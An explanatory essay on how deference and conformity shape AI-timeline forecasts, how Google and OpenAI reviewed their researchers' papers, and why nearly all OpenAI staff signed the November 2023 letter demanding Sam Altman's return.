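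He proposes that insiders use what they know about how their group came to its beliefs. If the group started with ordinary views and changed them after doing research, an insider should move towards the group's views. If the group's views were unusual from the beginning, she should move away from them.

In Trammell's numerical example, half the population starts out as sceptics, who give an event a 33% chance, and half as enthusiasts, who give it 50%. A researcher then investigates. There is a 10% chance that she finds evidence that justifies raising her probability by 17 percentage points, a 10% chance that she finds evidence that justifies lowering it by as much, and an 80% chance that she finds nothing useful. Everyone learns that she ended up at 50%. She may have been a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing, and the latter is eight times as likely. A sceptical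 outsider should therefore move only a ninth of the way towards her view, from 33% to 35%. A sceptical friend who knows that she used to be a sceptic can go from 33% to 50%, while one who knows that she was always an enthusiast shouldn't move at all.

Trammell gives effective altruists' views slightly more weight than other people's on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Many of them were worried before anyone had done much research, and people who found the idea crazy tended to leave, so selection explains part of the agreement. He gives their views much more weight on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, because he thinks most believers started with typical views and changed their minds after a lot of research. He gives their views less weight on whether polyamory works well, since he sees no sign that they have thought about it more than others.

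The test's results are mixed for timelines. Cotra and Kokotajlo have both researched the question at length, which is a reason to give their forecasts extra weight. People who picked up those forecasts in conversation have added nothing to them. An insider is well placed to know which of her friends did the research and which picked up the forecasts from others, but she may also be inclined to believe flattering things about her friends. Trammell suggests checking by asking why outsiders haven't bothered to find out what the group knows. Investors would profit from knowing that explosive growth was coming, so their lack of interest needs an explanation.

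### Deference that nobody announces

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written about deference in effective altruism, separates deferring to people because they know better from deferring to them because they are in charge. An engineer can follow her manager's plan while thinking it mistaken, and large projects would be impossible if nobody did. Problems arise when people confuse the two. An employee may come to believe something her manager meant only as a working assumption. If managers take agreement as a sign of good judgement, junior staff also have a reason to present the manager's opinion as their own.

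Cotton-Barratt proposes that leaders ask openly for cooperation when they need it. He thinks effective altruists are reluctant to do so because they value independent thought, and that they may end up pressing people to agree instead. He is more comfortable with a whole community relying on one report or one prediction market, provided everyone knows this is happening. Unannounced deference can also leave followers out of date. If Cotra changes her forecast, people who got the old one from a friend of a friend may keep repeating it for months.

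The LessWrong essay *Dangers of deference* (2022) explains why opinions adopted from others are hard to update. Suppose one person expects advanced AI in 2040 because she thinks computing power will keep getting cheaper, and another expects it in 2040 because she said so. If prices stop falling, she can revise her forecast immediately. He doesn't know that prices matter, so he has to wait for her to revise hers. He also has less reason to look for evidence, because he will defer to her whatever he finds.

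In a November 2025 essay, the same writer recalled being asked in 2016 why they were working on decision theory and giving an elaborate account of how it might help make AI safe. A more honest answer, the writer said, would have been that Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting and they knew some mathematics. The writer partly blamed this kind of deference for the whole community putting too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. The writer also thought the apparent consensus on AGI within ten years was overconfident and less of a consensus than it seemed.

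Wei Dai, another long-standing contributor to LessWrong, questioned why people had deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy at all. Several of Yudkowsky's judgements had looked wrong to Dai at the time, and he thought that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have studied the main strategic questions for themselves. The writer replied that becoming an expert in even one of them would take a career. Both may be right, since a newcomer has to defer on most questions, but a community of several hundred people could have divided them up and had somebody check each one.

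Groups can also conform in whom they dismiss, which a commenter on Clarke's post called anti-deference. If the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that current methods cannot produce AGI, and nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, people may respond by expecting AGI even sooner. Clarke's survey could not have detected this, because he asked only whom people deferred to.

### Reporting two views instead of one

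Clarke asked people to name their sources when they give a timeline. Others go further and recommend reporting an independent impression separately from an all-things-considered view. *Independent impression*, an EA Forum wiki entry, traces the concept to 2008, when Rolf Nelson complained in a blog comment that it had no accepted name.

*EA Concepts* gives an example of what the second number adds. Aaron thinks the chance of rain is 60%, and Max privately thinks it is 80%. Aaron speaks first, so Max averages the two numbers and says 70%. Aaron then averages 60% and 70% to get 65%. Both averaged, but they reached different answers because Max's 70% already included Aaron's 60%. If Max had said "80% on my own, 70% after hearing you", they would both have ended at 70%.

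The remedy works less well when people can't tell their two views apart. Max knew his own opinion before Aaron spoke, but somebody who has read LessWrong for five years may not know what she would think about timelines without it. Writing down an answer before hearing others, as reviewers at ICML did, would keep the two views separate. People can still do this for a new model or test result, but it is too late for the broad question of when AGI will arrive.

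People also disagree about what counts as an independent view. Clarke says that someone who hears an argument and finds it convincing isn't deferring. One of his commenters thinks this is too generous, since people often use technical reasons as an excuse to adopt the opinion of whoever gave them. A friend who expects AI soon may also not mention the arguments against that view. Having people report their views separately stops them from copying each other, but they can still share errors. If 100 people put their own numbers into Cotra's Bio Anchors model, they can all truthfully report independent impressions, but a flaw in the model would make them all wrong.

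Richer reporting can also help with decisions. In the comments on Trammell's essay, a critic imagines a plan that you think has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. You expect to gain $900 and the experts expect $10, for an average of $455. Averaging the probabilities (50%) and payoffs ($550) separately, then multiplying them, gives only $275. The critic concludes that all-things-considered probabilities should rarely guide action.

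Trammell disagrees, and the arithmetic supports him. If you give your view and the experts' view equal weight, the plan succeeds mostly in the cases where you are right and the payoff is large. The expected payoff *given success* is $910, and multiplying that by the 50% chance of success gives $455. The error was to multiply the correct all-things-considered probability of 50% by an average payoff that ignored the link between success and a large payoff. People need to hear both views, not just the combined 50%, to do this calculation.

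None of these writers has data on whether groups that report two numbers forecast better. Reporting both takes little effort, and even a rough attempt would have helped the newcomer who heard "2040" five times. Naming the source may matter more than the second number, since a critic who hears "2040, because Cotra says so" can examine Cotra's reasons.

### Forecasts that moved in 2026

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His colleague Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount.

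Metaculus users' median date for "weakly general AI", by contrast, became later between November 2025 and July 2026, and by late July it was August 2028. If everyone were simply following Kokotajlo, the two forecasts should have moved in the same direction. This difference is only weak evidence against herding, because the forecasters were answering different questions. The Metaculus question is about a single system that can pass a fixed set of tests, and an AI could transform programming without anyone building a system that passes them all.

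A median forecast can also move later without any bad news. Someone who always thinks an event is about two years away will push her date back by eight months if eight months pass without it. Because the two forecasts ended up within a few months of each other, an outsider might think that forecasters had converged on 2028, but the forecasts were for different events.

Forecasters can also use one another's views as reference points without copying them. In a comment on the April update, one forecaster placed his own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at his numbers more closely, he corrected this to fairly close to Lifland's, and added that his views weren't very stable.

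In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and new methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their earlier model relied on "time horizons" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Time horizons measure the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. Lifland and colleagues now thought this approach had huge weaknesses, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder. They added estimates based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers, and they preferred the second. Such detailed reasoning makes it easier for readers to disagree with one part of a forecast instead of accepting or rejecting the whole.

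### The alarm of November 2026

A much larger shift followed on 5 November 2026, when METR published a report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it said could help competitors.

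Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opens by quoting three alarmed people. Kokotajlo thought that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would probably happen in 2027. Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Cotra, now at METR, wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Most people in the community still thought such extreme risks were more likely a few years away.

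All three were among the five people to whom Clarke's respondents most often deferred in 2022. Their judgements are probably closer to three expert readings of much the same evidence than to three independent discoveries, though a reader who follows them might feel that each had separately confirmed the danger. Cotra works for the organisation that wrote the report and, according to Mother Jones, is married to Christiano. The three experts' agreement is still some evidence, since each could have read the report and been unimpressed.

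The timing is more suggestive of herding. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new forecasts had moved in the right direction but complained that many people should have changed theirs months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If people had that information and changed their minds only when respected colleagues did, they were following the colleagues. But they may have been waiting for someone outside the companies to check, which is reasonable because AI companies have an interest in making their technology sound powerful. In that case, readers who could not see the redacted evidence were knowingly deferring to METR.

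Forecasters reached different conclusions. Mowshowitz put the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project did, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also warned that people who talk about timelines often have different milestones in mind.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagreed more fundamentally. He pointed out that several famous forecasts of rapid progress use the same METR data, which comes from tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, while ordinary work is messier. According to internal OpenAI figures he cited, the length of real research tasks that the company's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. Because these figures come from a different source and a different kind of task, a forecaster can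 learn more from them than from another opinion by someone who has read the METR report.

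## Company review of research papers at Google and OpenAI

People who forecast AI progress, or its effect on jobs, rely heavily on research from AI companies, and those companies decide what their employees may publish. In 2020, Google researchers accused their employer of making papers more flattering to its technology. In 2025, an economist reportedly left OpenAI because he was frustrated by limits on what his team could publish.

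A company's interests can change the published record in four ways:

- Managers can block a paper, so outsiders never see the result.
- They can change its wording, so the result appears but sounds milder.
- They can steer researchers towards some topics and away from others. Everything the company publishes may then be accurate, but nobody there has studied the awkward questions.
- Authors can censor themselves because they expect trouble, and then managers never need to intervene.

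When a company blocks or rewords a paper, there are usually drafts and emails that a journalist may obtain. Self-censorship often leaves no trace, because a researcher who decides against a study never drafts a paper about it. The best-documented methods may therefore not be the most common.

The tobacco industry showed how much funders can steer research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the industry's Council for Tobacco Research gave university scientists hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of the resulting work was good science, but most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge of funding, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous.

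### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google already checked its researchers' papers for problems such as disclosed trade secrets, and in 2020 it added a review for "sensitive topics". Reuters described the new review that December, drawing on internal web pages, correspondence and interviews, in a story Insurance Journal ran as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as bias in Google's own services, face analysis, systems that recommend content, self-driving vehicles, the oil industry and China. According to one internal page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

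Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

| Subject of the paper | Draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Mentioned YouTube and raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation | Named no Google products and said the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content |
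| AI for understanding a foreign language | Referred to mistakes made by Google Translate | Said that the authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they fixed inaccurate translations |
| AI that reproduces personal data and copyrighted text | Said that this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | Kept the finding but left out the legal risks |

The first case is the most troubling, because the published version replaced a warning with something close to its opposite. A senior manager had told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but also not to hide from the real challenges. The evidence for the second case is a single unnamed source. The third is easier to defend, since computer scientists may be poor judges of whether something breaks the law, and a company has obvious reasons not to publish amateur legal opinions about its own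 technology. Google also let the authors publish their main finding, which was unflattering.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. Three altered papers would be a small share of those, but Reuters could count only the cases it heard about. Four staff researchers told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of possible harms. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said it would be "a serious problem of censorship" if the company blocked publication for reasons unrelated to good peer review.

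The policy required researchers to consult other departments before starting their research, which could have led them to avoid whole topics. Reuters did not report anyone abandoning a study for that reason, so this is an inference from how the policy worked.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, who was known for showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. In late 2020, Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper called "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". She had written it with several Google colleagues and outside academics, including the linguist Emily Bender.

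MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft paper on the risks of large language models. The draft argued that these models used a lot of energy, that their training data was too vast to check for racist or sexist text, and that their fluent writing could fool people. It also argued that research on them diverted effort from AI that might actually understand language. Google had a direct commercial interest in the subject because its search engine used a language model called BERT.

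Gebru and Dean each described the dispute in an email to colleagues, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed both. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before a conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He said that reviewers from several departments then decided the paper fell short of Google's standards, and that it ignored later research on making language models more efficient and less biased.

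Gebru wrote that she had told the policy and public relations teams about the paper before anyone wrote it. In two months they contacted her only to ask for updates. She had also sent it to more than 30 researchers for feedback. At a meeting called with a few hours' notice, her manager's manager told her to retract it. Her own manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but nobody would tell her who had written them. She sent a detailed reply, which she said Google ignored.

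Both accounts of the timing may be true, since Gebru could have announced her plans early and still submitted the finished paper for formal review late. The more important disagreement is whether Google's objection was really scholarly. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some work on efficiency and bias, which it argued had not gone far enough. It could still have missed important studies, but authors can usually fix that, and Dean's email does not mention offering them the chance.

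Gebru and Google also disagree about how she left. Dean wrote that she had threatened to resign unless Google met several conditions, such as naming everyone it had consulted about the paper, and that Google accepted her resignation. Gebru said that she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday and that Google fired her instead. According to NDTV, Google also told her that an email she had sent to a group for women at the company and their allies was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". In it, she had complained about the dispute over the paper and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference. The reason Google gave for ending her employment immediately was therefore partly separate from the paper. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

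"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was published at a conference in 2021, so Google did not keep it from the public. Having co-authors outside Google probably helped. One of them, Bender, was a tenured professor who credited academic freedom for her ability to speak openly. She asked MIT Technology Review not to name the Google co-authors because they might face repercussions, and she feared "a chilling effect" on other research. Her concerns don't show that anyone dropped a study. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through Google's sensitive topics review.

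### OpenAI's economic research team

The OpenAI case involves economists who study how AI affects work. Tom Cunningham left the company's economic research team in September 2025, and WIRED reported on his reasons that December. According to eWeek's summary of that report, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had also left in recent months, but eWeek does not give that person's reasons.

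Some of WIRED's anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs, and preferred favourable results like a report that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day. DigiconAsia's *Economist’s real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025), another summary of the reporting, adds that the company had cut back on studies like its 2023 paper on which occupations were most exposed to AI. Neither summary names a paper that OpenAI blocked or quotes a passage that it changed.

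Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the concerns in an internal message that WIRED saw. He wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects but was also "an actor in the world (the leading actor in fact)" and should take responsibility for outcomes. This could mean that OpenAI should publish problems with proposed solutions, or that it should withhold problems until it has solutions. A spokesperson denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024.

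The team's place in the company somewhat supports Cunningham's complaint. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is known for managing political crises. An economist in that position may learn which results please his superiors even if no one rejects a paper.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, had made a milder complaint when he left in October 2024. He wrote that OpenAI was so prominent, and reviewed its publications "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding his team, which worked on preparing for advanced AI, and reassigning its staff. Brundage's statement is good evidence that review limited what he published, but it does not show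 whether managers rejected his papers or he gave up on some because approval took too much effort.

A company can also steer research through its budget, without objecting to any conclusion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports that Jerry Tworek left OpenAI because he thought its focus on measures such as user growth had made risky basic research impossible.

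OpenAI has continued to publish on jobs. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs, and identifies some at risk of automation. In June 2026 the company announced a programme to fund outside economists (Republic World, *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*). In November it released *Work at the Frontier*, a study of shifting demand for freelance work. These publications count against the claim that OpenAI avoids the subject altogether. They are weaker evidence about its practices in 2025, because they all came after the criticism became public, and they cannot show whether OpenAI held back less welcome results.

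### Documented and inferred influence

| Way of shaping the record | Google in 2020 | OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a paper | Documented, though the motive is disputed | Alleged, with no paper named |
| Changing the wording | Documented in correspondence for one paper and reported by sources for others | No specific example |
| Steering the topic | The policy is documented, but its effect on topics is inferred | Former employees and anonymous sources describe it, and OpenAI denies suppressing research |
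| Self-censorship | Inferred from the fear of repercussions | Inferred from complaints about review |

The evidence is much stronger for Google than for OpenAI because Reuters saw a draft and learned what was in internal emails. OpenAI may have interfered less, or it may have influenced researchers before they wrote anything down.

### Industry's place in AI research

Company review affects more of the literature as companies do more of the research. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured this growth, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* gives their main results. Companies recruited 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. The share of papers at ten leading conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. That year, their image-recognition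 models were on average 29 times as big as those from universities.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) counted author affiliations in 58,687 papers on language technology. Over the full period, 28% had at least one author from industry, and in 2024 more than a third did. About nine in ten of these papers also had an author from outside industry, so company and academic research are hard to separate. Company papers may also have a disproportionate influence. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger and colleagues, 2020) found they received about twice as many citations as other papers. Researchers might cite company papers more because they defer to famous companies, but the companies also have the computing power to produce results that other researchers need.

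Academics often have financial ties to companies too. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point in their careers. They couldn't determine the funding of another 118, so the true share could be from 29% to 73%. These are elite universities, which probably attract more company money than most.

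In Abdalla and Abdalla's data, companies had funded 58% of the professors who had published on AI ethics (19 of 33) and the same share of all the professors who worked on AI (48 of 83). Companies may therefore have been funding AI researchers of every kind rather than courting potential critics. Abdalla and Abdalla say that they cannot prove any intention to influence academics, but they argue that the money distorts research anyway, because professors who need grants will choose projects that companies are likely to fund.

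Readers often cannot see these ties. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the ACL did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an article on AI policy did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. Readers can use disclosures to decide what to check, but not to determine whether a conclusion is wrong. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's warning about industry influence, for example, came from an MIT project with grants from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture.

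### Differences without pressure

Bosten and Kleinberg counted ties but did not compare the conclusions of company and academic authors. They suggest using their data for that comparison, and also tracking how researchers' work changes after they join a company. Brookings reports that Klinger and colleagues compared topics and found that company researchers concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and paid less attention to ethics and to uses such as health care.

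That pattern can arise without companies steering anyone. Companies have more data and computers, so they hire people who want to use them. Academics also choose topics according to the resources they have. In beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*, Ahmed says many of the academics he spoke to had given up lines of research because they lacked the computing power or engineers to compete.

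A gap in conclusions is just as ambiguous. Suppose a company's economists complete 100 accurate studies of AI and work, half of them favourable to AI. If the company publishes all 50 favourable studies and 20 of the others, 71% of the published studies will be favourable.

Now suppose the company publishes everything, but its economists study different questions from academics. Whoever does the studies, 90% of those on time saved are favourable, and 30% of those on job losses are. If academics spend a third of their effort on time saved and the rest on job losses, half their studies will be favourable. If the company's economists spend 70% of their effort on time saved and the rest on job losses, 72% of their studies will be favourable. An outsider who counted conclusions could hardly tell this company from the one that hid 30 studies.

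The economists might have studied time saved because their managers preferred it, or because the company has more records of how people use AI than of who loses a job. Selection could also produce such a gap, as it could have between academics and industry researchers in the 2022 survey.

Evidence from medicine gives some reason to suspect pressure anyway. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as those with no industry money to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. Part of that difference could arise because companies fund studies of products they already have reason to think are good.

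It is also hard to tell which conclusions serve an AI company's interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large share of office work. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favorable regulation. OpenAI's critics suspect it of playing down the same danger for commercial reasons. If both warnings and reassurances can count as evidence of self-interest, readers can infer little about a company's motive from its conclusion alone.

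A finding that plainly hurts the company is more informative, because researchers who publish one probably have strong evidence for it, like the dissenters in Mohseni and Williams's model.

### The case that company researchers know more

Company researchers may reach different conclusions because they have better evidence. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the start of 2026, and OpenAI's economists can study how those people use it. tportal's *OpenAI tvrdi*, a Croatian report on a *Financial Times* interview, says some academics accused the company of publishing selectively. Chatterji replied that his team had increasingly reliable data and could study what was really happening instead of relying on theory.

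His view of jobs also has some independent support. At a European Central Bank conference in 2026, he said that the mass job losses many people feared had not appeared. 杨 reports in the Chinese news story *AI会带来失业？OpenAI经济学家：不会！* that the bank's own researchers had seen no sign of mass layoffs caused by AI either.

Economists with better data on how people use ChatGPT don't necessarily know more about employment, however. A chat log can show that a clerk wrote a report faster, but it won't show that her employer later chose not to replace a colleague who left. Outsiders could judge for themselves if they had the same records. In The Indian Express's *‘India is poised to lead global AI adoption’*, Chatterji said in February 2026 that OpenAI would release Signals, a database showing how people use AI. If outside economists reach the company's conclusions from such data, that will be evidence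 that OpenAI's economists were right for good reasons.

Insiders' greater knowledge also explains only part of what happened in these two cases. It could explain why Google's reviewers noticed missing studies in Gebru's paper, but not why a manager asked other authors for a positive tone. Gebru, Mitchell and Cunningham were also company researchers. Cunningham had co-authored OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT, according to his profile at METR, where he now works. Although his inside knowledge is a reason to trust him over an outside economist, it doesn't justify trusting OpenAI's executives over him.

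## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, nearly every employee signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, if the board did not bring him back. By comparison, the more than 1,400 Google employees who protested Timnit Gebru's departure were a minority of the company's staff. Two of the most senior people who signed the OpenAI letter later testified that they had serious doubts about Altman's honesty, though an outsider could easily conclude from the letter that the people who knew him best trusted him.

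### From the firing to the return

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business. On Friday 17 November, four of its six members removed Altman as chief executive and took him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, off the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. They accused Altman of a lack of candour that made it hard for them to do their job. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), OpenAI declined to answer questions about the accusation.

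The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Over the weekend, talks about Altman's return failed and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. At 12:17 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, The Information (2023) reported that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. At 6:49 a.m. it reported that OpenAI's staff were threatening to quit.

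Data Center Dynamics quotes the letter, in which staff told the directors, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". The staff added that Microsoft had promised them all jobs "should we choose to join".

The number of signatures grew within hours. Tech Monitor (2023) reported 505, including Murati's and Sutskever's, and *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) reported nearly 600. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that more than 700 of the 770 employees had signed by 3:43 p.m. Pacific time. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) gives 747 by the end of the day, or 97% of the staff. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. On Tuesday, OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman.

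### Two signatories who distrusted Altman

Murati and Sutskever explained their actions under oath in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Murati's name was first on the letter, according to The Verge Today (2026). She testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she had still wanted him to stay and had pressed the board to justify firing him.

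Murati thought OpenAI might fall apart. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report on her testimony, says she feared researchers would leave for Google DeepMind or Musk's xAI. She planned to keep them together partly by rallying them around Microsoft.

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before voting to do it. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he compiled a 52-page document for the board, alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". Three days after the vote, he signed the letter. He testified that otherwise "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, 2026).

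Both signers may have sincerely wanted Altman back because they expected something worse without him. But a colleague reading the list could see only their names, not their reasons, as in an information cascade. Someone who knew that Sutskever had helped fire Altman might reasonably have taken his signature as a sign that the accusations were wrong.

Other employees may not have meant the threat to resign literally. Current and former staff told Business Insider soon afterwards that they thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic and that they expected to lose money by moving there, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). If the threat was a bluff, the letter does not show that 747 people would have resigned for Altman.

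### Why nearly everyone signed

Employees had good reason to think the board had acted badly. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reports that the directors acted in haste because they expected Altman to fight back, and gave staff only a minimal explanation. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, reports that the directors were also reluctant to give reasons to the executives, even when the executives issued a 30-minute ultimatum.

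This explains the anger in the letter better than it explains the demand that Altman return, since staff could have asked for an explanation or an investigation first. Most employees knew almost nothing about the board's case against Altman, so the 747 signatures are poor evidence of whether that case was sound.

Staff may also have deferred to Altman's account of events. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." If the reports were true, some employees heard Altman's side from people they knew and the board's from a short public statement. But McCauley was a party to the dispute and was repeating what others had told her. Staff also seem to have cared about more than Altman, since they complained in the letter that replacing Murati had gone against the company's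 interests.

Fear of being a visible non-signer probably mattered more as the day went on. When 505 people had signed, a doubter was one of about 265 who had not. By the end of the day she was one of 23, and Sam Altman, whose return she had not supported, might soon be her boss again. Declining to sign is much less conspicuous when most colleagues have not signed either, as with the 2026 letter, which 394 OpenAI employees signed according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni).

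Wccftech, also relaying Business Insider, reports that some employees felt pressure to sign. It doesn't say how many, and their accounts are anonymous and second-hand. Fear of standing out is a poor explanation for the first few hundred signatures, because they came before anyone could know that refusing would be rare, though pressure from a manager or a close colleague could have affected people at any stage.

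Employees also had a financial reason to want the company to survive. Fortune (2023) reports that investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI. The offer was due to close in early December, the investors had not yet paid, and Fortune judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. A typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, according to Best of AI, an automated summary of the Business Insider report. Microsoft had said it would match employees' pay, but some doubted it would.

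One signature among hundreds was unlikely to save the sale, but signing was easy. Suppose an employee would lose $1 million if OpenAI collapsed, and her signature lowered the chance of that by one in a thousand. Signing would be worth $1,000 to her. An employee who thought well of Altman, or was afraid to refuse, could have signed without considering the money.

It is hard to tell whether employees signed for money or out of concern for the company. Sutskever testified that he had signed to save OpenAI, and his stake in it was worth about $5 billion two years later. The very high turnout makes the motives harder to separate. If a fifth of the staff, or 154 people, had no shares to sell, at least 85% of them signed, because only 23 employees did not sign. The order in which people signed would be more informative, because those with the most at stake might have signed first.

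The last possible explanation is selection, since some people who disagreed with Altman had already left. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic (Fortune, 2023). But many people would have had to leave for departures alone to explain the 97% agreement. It would have taken 60 additional employees refusing to sign to lower support to 90%, and 164 to lower it to 80%. Even a few departures could have mattered if one of those people would have openly refused to sign, since in Kuran's threshold model one open refusal can lead to others. OpenAI may also have hired people who were likely to side with Altman, which would not show up in a count of departures.

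Records that OpenAI or its employees may still have could help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|
| Shared judgement of the board | Whether employees who knew the board's evidence were slower to sign than colleagues in similar jobs |
| Loyalty or deference to Altman | Whether people whom Altman or Brockman phoned signed sooner, and whether staff would have accepted Murati as a permanent replacement |
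| Fear of standing out | Private messages from late signers, and what later happened to the 23 who did not sign |
| The share sale | Whether employees with many shares to sell signed before recent hires |
| Earlier departures | Why people left before November 2023, and whether they would have signed |

The testimony and press reports fit a mixture of these explanations better than any single one. Employees distrusted the board's handling of the firing, and many had both money and years of work to lose. Almost everyone could have signed for these reasons without agreeing about Altman. A wish to save the company explains the letter without groupthink, although some of the conditions in Janis's groupthink model were present, including stress and an outside threat.

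### The board's reasons and the outside review

The former directors later gave a fuller account. Fortune (2026) quotes Toner's testimony that "no one single cause" lay behind the firing. She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. McCauley testified that the directors doubted what he told them and had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. If she was right, employees were conforming in their behaviour well before they signed the letter.

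After Altman's return, a committee of OpenAI's reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024).

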